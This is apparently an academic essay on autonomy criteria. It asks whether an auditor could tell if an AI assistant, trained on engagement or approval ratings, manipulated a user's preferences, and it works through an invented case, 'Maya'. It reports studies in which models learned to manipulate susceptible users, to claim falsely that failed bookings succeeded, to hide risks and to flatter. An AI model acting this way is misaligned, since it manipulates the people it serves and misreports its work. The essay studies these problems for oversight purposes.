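# Observability and resistance to manipulation in criteria of autonomy

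## The overseer, the influencer and the person whose preferences change

Personal autonomy is the capacity to govern one's own life, acting on motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. The idea is central to Kant's moral philosophy and John Stuart Mill's liberalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), it also recurs in debates on education, medical ethics and legal rights. In these debates it serves mainly to protect people's choices, since others need a strong justification for interfering with a choice that is the person's own.

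Since the 1970s, philosophers have tried to state criteria of autonomy, the conditions under which a desire belongs to the person who has it. Their stock examples are hypnosis, brainwashing and addiction, and they usually stipulate the facts. The reader knows that the hypnotist implanted the desire, and the only question is whether it counts as the person's own under the theory. Outside thought experiments, someone must judge from limited evidence whether a preference is the person's own. We call whoever makes this judgment the overseer, and the agent that shaped the preference the influencer. An influencer may be a human being or an AI system, and it gains from some of the preferences it could produce but not from others.

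### Satisfied preferences as evidence

People usually judge a service by whether it gives customers what they want. This works fairly well as long as the service does not shape what they want. A financial adviser can earn a good review either by investing better or by talking the client into wanting less, and the review does not show which he did.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked this out for AI systems. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step to collect reward, and let the human's way of scoring outcomes change along with the world. At step *t* the person is in a cognitive state θ_t, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and she scores that step by the standards of that state. A system that tries to please people as they are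 at each moment then maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where *s* is the state of the world, *a* the system's action, *R* the person's score and *H* the number of steps. Nothing in the sum penalises changing θ. In their example, Bob does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, and he scores the first exposure at −100. The exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. After three steps the total stands at +100, and for any horizon longer than two steps the system does best by converting Bob and keeping him converted.

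Scoring everything by Bob's original standards removes this incentive but locks those standards in, so someone who began with an unhealthy habit of thought would get an assistant that works to preserve it. Scoring by his final standards is worse, because the person Bob becomes then judges the process that changed him. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found a fault in each. Some reward influence that people would object to, and the cautious ones often rule out every policy except doing nothing.

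They also observe that the scores alone don't determine how we should judge the influence. If every score in Bob's case stays the same but the story is about a man who hates exercise until a coach wins him over, the same influence can look welcome. We need something besides the scores to distinguish the coach from the conspiracy feed, and a criterion of autonomy is an obvious candidate.

Influence can't simply be forbidden, because an assistant that answers questions at all will change what some people want, and an overseer who interviews them may do so too. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research in psychology and economics that counts against the idea that people have ready-made preferences to report. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate, so asking someone what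 she prefers is already an intervention.

The incentive also shows up in trained systems. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on simulated user feedback. They found that the models learned to manipulate susceptible users even when only 2% of users were susceptible, while behaving properly with the rest.

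### Maya and the auditor

The running example is an invented case in which an AI assistant advises a woman called Maya for a year. Its developer trains it with a reward for continued use, so it increasingly does whatever keeps people coming back. Maya starts the year planning to return to university, but by the end she has dropped the plan and wants the assistant to run her finances. She is content with both decisions. An auditor, who can question Maya and read the conversations, must decide whether her new preference counts as her own.

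The auditor does not have to judge whether Maya chose well, because people often make poor choices autonomously and a manipulator can push someone into a good one.

Maya's year might have gone in two ways. In the first, the assistant helped her work out what the degree would cost, she noticed that she had wanted it mainly to please her parents, and she handed over the bookkeeping because it bores her. In the second, the assistant warmly agreed with each of her doubts about university and answered each burst of enthusiasm with a list of practical obstacles, until she found the whole plan tiresome. Meanwhile, it took over so many small decisions about money that she stopped trusting herself with large ones. In both cases, Maya might give the auditor the same answers, and the transcripts might contain no lies.

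Researchers who study real conversations face much the same difficulty. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer chat service of Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's picture of reality, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distortion of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. However, moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received approval at a higher rate than usual.

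All of this concerns potential distortion. A transcript rarely reveals a user's authentic values, so Sharma and colleagues counted a distortion as actual only when the conversation contained some sign of it, such as the user's later regret. By that measure they found no distorted value judgements, but they warn against reading this as good news, since distortion can happen without the user noticing. If Maya never regretted anything, for example, her case would not show up in such data.

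*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes a user very like her, whose judgement an AI system has gradually taken over and who may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement. The paper concludes that surface consent is "not evidence of autonomy", which is too strong if taken literally. Contentment is some evidence of autonomy if people who have kept their own judgement are contented more often than people who have lost it. That evidence weakens the more an influencer can make people contented whether or not they have kept their judgement, and Maya's assistant is rewarded for doing so.

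### What makes a preference one's own

Theories of autonomy commonly require both competence and authenticity. Competence conditions require that a person can reason and control herself, and that she is free of crippling pathology and systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions concern the relation between a person and her desires. In Harry Frankfurt's version, she must want to be moved by the desire that moves her. A person can meet the competence conditions without meeting the authenticity conditions. For example, an influencer might leave Maya's ability to reason intact and still give her a desire that is not her own.

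Accounts also differ over whether the content of a desire matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes most accounts as procedural, meaning that they count any choice as autonomous if the person has endorsed it through critical reflection. A substantive account adds a requirement about values or attitudes. Susan Wolf's strong version requires the capacity to tell right from wrong, while Paul Benson's weaker version requires only that the person regard herself as worthy to act, with some trust in and respect for herself.

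These differences would show in an audit. Under Benson's condition, the second history counts against Maya's preference because it leaves her no longer trusting her own judgement about money. A theorist who held that nobody can autonomously hand her affairs to someone else would reject Maya's preference in both histories. An auditor could easily reach that verdict, because it depends only on what Maya wants. The usual objection, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that this view limits autonomy to ways of life that the theorist happens to find acceptable.

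A person can be autonomous in general but lack autonomy with respect to one trait or motive. The standard example is addicted smokers, who run their own lives but cannot control one habit. The question about Maya likewise concerns one preference, and nobody proposes to take away her right to vote or sign a contract.

Whether Maya counts as autonomous also depends on how high the threshold is set. Philosophers distinguish basic autonomy, which any adequate definition must attribute to most adults, from ideal autonomy, which few people, if any, ever reach. Maya meets the basic standard whatever the assistant did to her, and she fails the ideal standard along with nearly everyone else, including people who have never used an AI system. The auditor needs a standard between these two whose result depends on what happened during the year.

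For an overseer, though, the difference between criteria that matters most is where the deciding facts lie:

- A present-state criterion depends only on the person's attitudes and capacities now.
- A historical criterion depends on how the preference came about.
- A counterfactual criterion depends on what the person would think or feel under conditions that may never occur.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) uses the term "coherentist" for theories on which the origin of a person's higher-order attitudes is irrelevant to whether she governs herself. On these theories, an addict who has no objection to her addiction governs herself. Critics reply that if someone's education deprived her of the ability to question her own attitudes, her educators govern her, however well those attitudes fit together. Philosophers also disagree about whether the condition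 for autonomy must actually hold when the person acts, or whether it is enough that she *would* relate to her motives in the right way under specified circumstances.

In Maya's case, the auditor would examine Maya herself under a present-state criterion and the record of the year under a historical one. A counterfactual criterion might depend on how she would feel if she read that whole record while rested and unhurried, which she may never do.

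### Criteria and tests

Whether a criterion holds doesn't depend on whether anyone can tell. A test returns pass or fail based on what the overseer can observe. Suppose the criterion is that Maya stands by her choice without reservation. One test is to ask her whether she does, and pass the preference if she says yes. Her answer is evidence about the criterion, but it can be wrong. A false pass accepts a preference that violates the criterion (a failure of soundness, in proof-system terms), and a false fail rejects one that meets it (a failure of completeness).

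A criterion is *verifiable* when the overseer has enough evidence to determine whether it holds. For example, an auditor with the full transcripts and the fee schedule can verify whether the assistant ever told Maya something false about tuition fees, but not if the developer has deleted half the conversations.

A test is *robust* when a pass still implies that the criterion holds after an influencer has optimised to pass it. Asking Maya whether she stands by her choice may work well enough when her advisers were friends, who rarely coach anyone to pass a test. But if the developer rewards the assistant for every user who answers yes, training will favour whatever produces that answer. Users may say yes because they stand by the choice, but also because they are embarrassed at having changed course, tend to agree, or have gone a year without an alternative coming up. A yes is then no longer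 reliable evidence that the user stands by the choice.

Robustness alone is easy to achieve, since a test that fails everybody never gives a false pass. But that test would also classify the new preference of anyone in Maya's position as not her own, even if she had changed her mind after careful thought. To be useful, an overseer also has to keep false fails low.

### How skilled an influencer can be

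Robustness matters more when influencers are skilled. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well humans and AI models persuade in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people as targets. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, talked with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a human or a leading AI model, and participants were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic.

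The humans were serious opponents. Those from the persuasion tournament had finished at the top of a field of 1,154. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the positions everyone would argue and did an average of eight hours of paid research. Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced, against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
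|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, an AI persuader raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

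The AI's advantage over the coached debaters seems to come from the number of claims it makes. When the researchers limited it to human message length and typing speed, the advantage vanished, and the checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with the participant's sense that her partner had made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as true ones were. So an auditor who asks Maya whether the assistant informed her well should not put much weight on her answer.

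None of this shows that the AI violated anybody's autonomy. Giving people many arguments appears to address their judgement. In the conversations that the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to donate. A view on British policy is also very different from a plan of life.

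But the effect of one conversation does not need to last for Maya's assistant to influence her, because it talks to her all year. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a randomised trial of repeated use, in which 2,028 British adults talked every weekday for four weeks with AI models that sought a relationship with them to varying degrees. The trial was much shorter than Maya's year with her assistant.

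Against an influencer with this much skill and time, the criteria that are easier to check also seem easier to manipulate. The auditor can ask Maya what she thinks now, but her current views are also what a year of conversation affects most directly. How she came to those views, or what she would think after reflection she never carries out, looks harder to fake, but perhaps partly because hardly anyone can check it, and the auditor can't use a criterion that nobody can check. Does whatever makes a criterion verifiable also let the influencer satisfy the test falsely, or can a verifiable criterion still have a robust test?

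## Present endorsement as a criterion

The easiest question for an auditor to ask Maya is whether she endorses her new preference today. According to several of the best-known theories of autonomy, only this present endorsement matters to whether the preference is autonomous. If they are right, the auditor does not need to read the year's transcripts.

### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

Harry Frankfurt set out the most influential of these theories in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as Maya's desire to let the assistant run her finances. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Maya would have one if she wished she cared more about money. People can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A novelist whose hero smokes might want to feel the craving for a day so that she can describe it, but have no wish to smoke. Frankfurt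 therefore gives special importance to second-order *volitions*. A person has one when she wants a particular first-order desire to move her to act.

On this account, Maya hands over her finances autonomously if she wants to be moved by her desire to do so. If she would rather be someone who looks after her own money, but gives in each month to the habit of leaving it to the assistant, the habit moves her against her will.

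Frankfurt adds that Maya must be wholehearted. She might want to be moved both by her wish to delegate and by her wish to cope alone, and while that conflict lasts there is no fact about where she stands. Frankfurt later explained wholeheartedness as a kind of satisfaction, meaning that nothing in the person inclines her to change her attitude. She doesn't have to be enthusiastic about it, as long as she feels no restlessness.

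Other philosophers kept the idea of endorsement but replaced second-order desires with other attitudes. Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is only one more desire, and appealed instead to the person's values. His test is whether Maya judges delegation to be the thing most worth doing. Michael Bratman appeals to long-term plans, and others to what a person stably cares about. Gerald Dworkin's account requires both the capacity to rule oneself and deliberation that is independent of manipulation by others. The second requirement concerns how Maya reached her view, so only part of his account is a present-state criterion.

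According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy, all of these theories rest on the intuition that an action isn't fully someone's own if she repudiates it while performing it. One example is someone who hates herself for each drink she pours. If repudiating a motive makes it alien to her, then a motive she endorses is hers, however she came to endorse it. Her higher-order attitudes need not be rational or well informed. Strict versions even allow that a person acts autonomously on a desire so central to her identity that she could not will to resist it.

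A better reason than simplicity for ignoring history is that our attitudes have causes we did not choose. In the benign version of Maya's year, her original wish to go to university came largely from her parents, and nobody would think their influence needed investigating. If every outside cause disqualified a preference, nobody would have any preferences of her own. Incompatibilists accept something close to this, since they hold that we don't govern ourselves if causes independent of us fully explain what we do. Anyone who thinks that only some causes disqualify a preference has to say which ones and why. A theorist of present endorsement avoids that question, but has to give Maya's two histories the same verdict whenever they leave her in the same state of mind.

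### What an auditor can observe

The auditor still can't observe Maya's present attitudes directly, but can infer them from what she says, whether she keeps saying it, whether it fits with her other statements, and what she does.

Even a direct question is hard to frame, because "identifying with" a desire is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this ambiguity as one of the main objections to Frankfurt's approach. If identifying with a desire means acknowledging it as part of oneself, the condition is too weak, because people acknowledge their addictions in the same way. But the condition is too strong if it requires approving of the desire, since most people have traits that are their own and that they don't much like. So when Maya says "yes, that's me", the auditor doesn't know whether she is endorsing her reliance on the assistant or only acknowledging it. The auditor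 could ask more exactly whether her wish to delegate is the one she wants to act on, but few people have an answer to that ready, and some will make one up.

The auditor could ask Maya again a month later. On theories that appeal to plans or lasting cares, stability is part of the criterion, so a passing mood would fail it. On Frankfurt's theory, stability is only evidence of endorsement. In either case, an assistant that talks to Maya every day is well placed to keep her answer steady. Her plan to return to university was also stable until the assistant began to influence it, and the auditor would have to decide whether she has revised her long-term plans or lost control of them.

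If Maya praises the arrangement and then complains that she hates depending on others, an auditor has some reason to doubt that her endorsement is wholehearted. But people often contradict themselves, even about things they have thought through alone. A talkative assistant can also help her explain away the contradiction by suggesting that relying on software isn't really depending on anyone.

Behaviour is harder to coach than speech. If the assistant were unavailable for two weeks, Maya might open her bank statements, or she might leave the bills unpaid until it returned. Putting up with real inconvenience to keep the arrangement would show that her first-order desire for it is strong. But addicts also endure hardship for what they want, so this would be little evidence of whether she wants to be moved by that desire.

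Even then, the auditor can't be sure that Maya is sincere, since Maya may be embarrassed to admit a doubt. She also can't be sure that Maya is wholehearted. If satisfaction in Frankfurt's sense is the absence of any inclination to change, the auditor can look for signs of such an inclination and find none, but no observation can show that the inclination is absent. So a present-state criterion isn't automatically verifiable. Its advantage is that the auditor can collect relevant evidence by talking to the person in front of her.

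### Installing the endorsement along with the desire

Suppose a hypnotist gives his patient a new desire and a second-order volition in favour of it, and removes any restlessness she might feel about either. She now fully meets Frankfurt's criterion. An auditor who judges her preference autonomous is right about her attitudes, because she really has them, and better evidence about her state of mind would only confirm the verdict. If the verdict is wrong, the criterion is at fault, and a better test of whether she meets it would not correct the error.

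The problem can arise without a hypnotist. Marilyn Friedman describes a wife whose upbringing taught her that a good wife obeys. On reflection she approves of her wish to please her husband and disowns her occasional longing for a different life. A hierarchical theory then counts the obedience as hers and the longing as an intrusion. Friedman argues that the longing may be hers and the obedience the intrusion, because the upbringing shaped the wife's principles at least as much as her everyday wants. Irving Thalberg and Robert Noggle have raised related worries, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general objection that manipulation or oppression can taint a person's reflective judgements just as it taints her ordinary decisions. Those judgements may also be rationalisations that cover up what she wants. *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (Veltman and Piper 2014) treats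 whether such endorsed desires deserve credence at all as a central question for feminist philosophy. Alfred Mele sharpened the objection with a pair of people who share all their present attitudes and differ only in their pasts.

A natural repair is to require that the endorsement also be the person's own, but this starts a regress. Maya's desire to delegate would be her own only if she endorsed it, that endorsement would be her own only if she endorsed it too, and so on. She would need an endless series of attitudes, which nobody has. If the series may stop at some level, the attitude at the top is her own without being endorsed, and the theorist has to explain why her desire to delegate couldn't also have been her own without endorsement.

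Coherentists reply that the regress begins only if each attitude has to get its authority from a higher-order one. Frankfurt's satisfaction is a relation among the attitudes a person already has, not a further attitude. He compared it with checking a sum, where someone who has repeated the calculation and found no discrepancy can reasonably stop, though she could in principle go on checking forever. Theories that appeal to plans and cares can say something similar, since on these theories a desire is a person's own because it fits with the rest of her life, and no highest-order attitude is needed to authorize the others.

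This reply also deals with crude manipulation. A single implanted desire will usually clash with most of what a person wants, so she will disown it. To prevent that, a manipulator would have to change much of her outlook.

I think the reply answers the regress objection but not the manipulation objection, at least where the manipulator is patient. In the bad version of Maya's year, the assistant worked on her picture of university, her sense of the obstacles and her confidence about money until they all supported the same choice, rather than planting a single foreign desire that nothing else supported. The result is coherent because the assistant had time to make it so. Satisfaction is also an easy condition to meet if wearing someone out can end her restlessness.

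A committed coherentist can accept all this. She can say that the hypnotist wronged his patient, perhaps gravely, but that the patient still governs herself by the attitudes she now has. This position is respectable, since much of our horror at manipulation concerns what the manipulator did, and there is something insulting about telling Friedman's wife that her considered view of her own marriage doesn't count. But it doesn't help someone overseeing an influencer, because the more completely the influencer changes a person, the more surely that person meets the criterion. Philosophers who find this intolerable usually add a condition on how the endorsement came about, so the criterion no longer concerns only the present. They may require, for instance, that no distorting factor affected the person's reflection, or that her attitudes have an adequate causal history.

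### Choice blindness

Hypnotists who install whole outlooks are mostly hypothetical, but psychologists have produced a much smaller version of this manipulation with a card trick. In an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, a participant looks at photographs of two faces and picks the more attractive one. The experimenter then uses sleight of hand to give her the photograph she rejected, and asks why she chose it. Many participants don't notice the switch and give reasons. Johansson and Hall called this effect choice blindness.

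Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) summarise later work on choice blindness in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. Researchers have replicated the effect in various domains. People often invent explanations for a choice they didn't make, and within seconds some of them come to like the rejected option more. When this happens, the experimenter has given someone both a slightly changed preference and reasons for it. A strict theory of present endorsement has to count the new preference as hers if she now stands by it.

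How often people catch the switch depends on the material. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports an experiment in which 60 participants each made 15 choices between neutral faces and 15 between sad ones, with three switches in each set. They caught about 34% of the switches with neutral faces and about 18% with sad faces. The figure for neutral faces agrees with what Johansson and others had found. Twenty-seven participants caught none of the three neutral switches. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes an experiment in which the experimenters altered people's own ratings of how sympathetic they had found something. Participants caught 107 of 264 alterations, and they did hardly any better when the alteration turned a favourable rating into an unfavourable one.

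Detection rates also depend on when the experimenter asks. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 adolescents caught about 10% of the switches as they happened but reported more than half of them when questioned later. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants making the kind of decision an eyewitness makes caught 19% of the changes at the time and 61% once later reports were included. Some people may claim afterwards to have noticed when they didn't, and others may have noticed at once but kept quiet.

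*Restoring sight in choice blindness* uses pupil measurements and behavioural evidence to argue that many supposedly blind participants do detect the switch, and that noticing it is a separate step from reporting it. Those who really do miss it may do so because they had only a faint impression of their choice to begin with.

This criticism makes people look less gullible, but it doesn't make interviewing them more reliable. The auditor hears the same fluent explanation whether the participant missed the switch and is mistaken about what she chose, or noticed it and is insincerely playing along.

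Maya has lived with her decision for months, whereas these participants had held theirs for moments, with almost nothing at stake. I wouldn't infer that anyone could swap a person's plan to study for a plan not to. The experiments support a narrower conclusion, that someone's ability to give good reasons for a preference is weak evidence that those reasons produced it. A result from *Self-delivered misinformation* is closer to Maya's case. The experimenters moved people's marks on a questionnaire by more than half the length of the scale, on average. Participants corrected 61% of these changes, but only eight of 54 realised that someone had tampered with their answers. When the others corrected an answer, they said that they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end. If Maya came across a message from last January that was enthusiastic about university, she might likewise conclude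 that she had been confused in January.

### AI systems that seek approval

Developers usually collect ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, instead of interviewing millions of users about their second-order volitions. A rating is a weak substitute for endorsement because it expresses an attitude towards a conversation, not towards a desire. Ratings are also the most common way present approval reaches an AI system as a reward.

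A 2024 experiment with simulated users by Williams and colleagues was an early demonstration of where this can lead. Their model had been through ordinary safety training, but it began to behave harmfully within a few rounds of retraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It learned to respond to a failed flight booking by claiming that the booking had succeeded, or by suggesting that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another setting, the simulated user was unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If she tried it, the simulation had her enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more simulated users tried the harmful activity.

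The second setting has the structure of the manipulation objection, because the system earns approval by bringing about the choice that its user then approves of. Williams and colleagues concede that the setting is unrealistic, since they wrote the happy outcome into it, and no human's preferences changed. Mixing safety data into the training, one of the remedies they tried, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the model's scores on safety evaluations. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes left behind subtler manipulation.

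More recent evidence comes from real users. Sharma and colleagues found higher approval for conversations with potential for distortion in a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The difference held separately for distortion of beliefs, value judgements and actions. It also held in every domain they looked at, so it isn't just because people rate conversations about relationships more generously.

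The users were seldom passive in these exchanges. They asked whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulating them, or what exactly to write to the partner, and they rarely pushed back on the answer. So one innocent explanation for the high ratings is that people got what they asked for. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deference isn't always a problem. Maya delegates in both versions of her year and would probably give a thumbs-up in both.

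An experiment can separate the effects of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with or flattery of the user, from differences between the people who seek it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in all. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two versions of GPT-4o. They instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint of the same title).

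| Outcome in the live conversations | Flattering version compared with the disapproving one |
|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher |
| Intention to use the model again for similar questions | 13% higher |

The other two experiments used written dilemmas in which online readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, and had larger effects on participants' judgement. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but the reply changed their view of who was right just as much. In their own words, participants were about as likely to describe the flattering version of the model as objective or fair as the disapproving one. Maya's view of her assistant's fairness may be no better a guide than her sense of having been well informed.

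Cheng and colleagues' results don't establish that approval rose as autonomy fell, because the study had no neutral version for comparison. When they tried neutral replies, people often read them as agreement. The gap in ratings may therefore come partly from the pleasure of being told one is right and partly from annoyance at being told one is wrong. The gap in conviction is also hard to interpret, because both versions pushed people towards a fixed verdict on a quarrel without direct evidence of what had happened. A participant who came away ready to apologise had not necessarily thought for herself either. The best reason to suspect the flattering version is that its replies less often mentioned the other person and that person's perspective, which the user would need to consider in order to judge. But this finding was exploratory, and participants answered the questions straight after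 a single conversation.

The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied have different weaknesses. Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and they rate it as a whole, so nobody knows what they would have thought of a less accommodating answer. The classifier also processed only one conversation at a time. Neither study measured autonomy, but I think they show that approval can rise when a system gives people less help in judging for themselves, which makes a high rating poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

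Training a system on human preferences doesn't necessarily make it flatter users. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies to provide a reward in training. This one had been trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose the best from larger and larger batches. The share of disempowering replies among those chosen changed little as the batches grew. So the preference model neither favoured such replies, as users apparently did, nor selected against them. The result is rough, because the prompts were artificial and the automated grader sometimes graded similar replies differently.

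Approval carries information when users have noticed the distortion, as one finding from rated conversations shows. Sharma and colleagues looked separately at conversations with signs that a distortion had happened. Approval was above average when the user had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when she had apparently acted or judged against her own values. The signs of the latter were often expressions of regret, as with the people who sent a message the AI had drafted and then protested that "it wasn't me", so the low ratings are not surprising.

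This suggests that Maya's auditor should treat a "no" differently from a "yes". If Maya said that she wished she had never handed over her finances, the auditor could believe her, because the assistant's training gave it an incentive to produce the opposite answer. But a disavowal is good evidence only when the influencer had nothing to gain from it. The wife in Friedman's example sincerely disowns her longing for another life, and Maya may disown her old wish to study in the same way, after a year with an assistant that gained from her giving it up.

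## Historical criteria and freedom from bypassing

Both versions of Maya's year can end with her equally contented and giving the same answers, so a criterion that separates them has to concern what happened during the year. Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, distinguishes two kinds of historical view. Positive historicism holds that an attitude belongs to a person only if she has a particular sort of past, while negative historicism requires only that she lack a particular sort of past. Negative historicism is easier for ordinary people to satisfy, since few of them arrived at their values by careful reflection. But it is awkward to audit, because the auditor has to establish that something did not happen.

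Much of this debate is about moral responsibility, particularly whether someone with implanted values deserves blame. That question is closely related to whether the person is autonomous, but an answer to one doesn't always apply to the other.

### Christman's conditions

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, starts from the fact that nobody is self-made and that every preference has outside causes. He therefore needed some way to separate ordinary influence from the kind that makes a desire someone else's work. His idea was to ask how the person regarded the influence while it was happening, or how she would have regarded it if she had noticed. Mele quotes the resulting conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). In outline, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

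- she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended;
- her lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
- the reflection in question is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Minimal rationality requires only that the person's beliefs not obviously contradict each other and that her preferences be transitive, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Christman rejected a stronger requirement that she have objectively good reasons, because her autonomy would then have little to do with her own judgements.

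He rejects any list of forbidden processes, such as one that bans hypnosis, because for each process on it we can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. An everyday example is a smoker who pays a hypnotist to remove her craving. She would not resist the treatment if she watched a recording of it, and it would be odd to tell her that her new indifference to cigarettes is not her own.

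In the benign version of Maya's year, she paid attention to the change in her plans and did not resist it. In the bad version she barely noticed the change, so the auditor has to ask whether she would have resisted if she had seen what the assistant was doing. The historical criterion therefore depends on a counterfactual, which the auditor can't settle from a transcript. Asking Maya in December doesn't settle it either, because the condition concerns how she would have responded while her desire was still developing, and by December she may be glad that somebody talked her out of the plan.

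Mele objected, among other things, that Christman's rationality condition applies only to reflection on how a desire developed. If someone took up gambling at twenty, understanding what she was doing, and was unable to stop at forty, nothing about her state at forty would count against her autonomy. Christman told him in correspondence that he also wished to require minimal rationality in the present. Mele welcomed this, but he thinks the present matters because of control. He describes a sprinter who hears a shout at the starting line and feels a weak desire to hold back, which she ignores because pranksters have shouted before. This desire doesn't make her less autonomous in wanting to run. If she judged it best not to run and could not control her desire to start, the case might be very different.

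In his reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman also acknowledged that his focus on desires had been narrow. Maya's case supports this, since the assistant worked on her beliefs about university and her confidence with money at least as much as on any desire. In 2009 he replaced the condition about resistance with one about whether the person would feel alienated from the trait.

### Ann and Beth

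Mele set out his own account in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). He assumes that people have some capacity, perhaps a modest one, to assess their values and to strengthen, weaken or abandon them. A value is practically *unsheddable* for someone at a given time if, given her psychology at that time, getting rid of it is not a real option for her except in extraordinary circumstances. Having such a value does not by itself threaten autonomy. Most parents, for example, could not stop caring about their children.

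On Mele's account, a person is under a kind of compulsion to hold a value when three conditions are met. First, she cannot shed the value because she acquired it by a route that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life. Second, she did not arrange the bypassing. Third, she has no other values, past or present, that would support her identifying with this one, except any that were themselves unsheddable products of bypassing she did not arrange. The smoker who arranged to be hypnotized is therefore not under this kind of compulsion.

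His best-known illustration concerns two academics. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard and loves it, and she developed her values under her own control. Beth is equally talented but has other things in her life, and her dean wishes she were more industrious. As Gorin retells the case in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), the dean hires psychologists who find out what motivates Beth. They then brainwash her, instilling the attitudes of a highly productive scholar and eradicating the values that had held her back. Beth now shares Ann's values, so if she asks herself whether she wants to live like this, she judges by those values and answers as Ann would.

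Both women meet Frankfurt's criterion, since each wants to be moved by her devotion to work. Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous in this respect. Ann's devotion may be just as unsheddable as Beth's, but Ann arrived at it through her own capacities, whereas the dean's psychologists bypassed Beth's capacities. Christman's conditions also seem to distinguish the two, since the earlier Beth would surely have resisted if she had known what the psychologists were doing.

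If the two women match in every present respect, an auditor who interviews them, watches them at work and scans their brains will get the same results for both. A test that uses only those results must treat them alike. If it passes both, it wrongly passes Beth, and if it fails both, it wrongly fails Ann. Choosing the verdict at random doesn't help, because a test that passes people in this condition with probability *p* has a false-pass rate of *p* for people like Beth and a false-fail rate of 1 − *p* for people like Ann, and the two rates always add up to 1. Better instruments don't change this, because they only measure the present more exactly.

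Real people are not perfect duplicates, and Beth might still remember liking her weekends. Matheson uses such traces to defend a criterion that refers only to the present. He imagines Larry, who volunteers at a hypnotist's show and leaves with a few implanted mental states that make him rob a bank the next day. The hypnotist has also given him a matching second-order volition, so Larry satisfies Frankfurt's criterion. Matheson agrees with the historicists that the robbery is not really Larry's doing, but he explains this by Larry's present psychology. The implanted states do not fit with his memories, feelings and plans, and even an ideal narrator who knew everything in Larry's mind could not tell a story in which robbing the bank made sense for him.

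This seems right about Larry, but it does not help against a patient influencer, and neither does the coherentist reply to crude manipulation. Maya's assistant had a year to supply her with a story in which she had always wanted to give up university.

### Whether history matters

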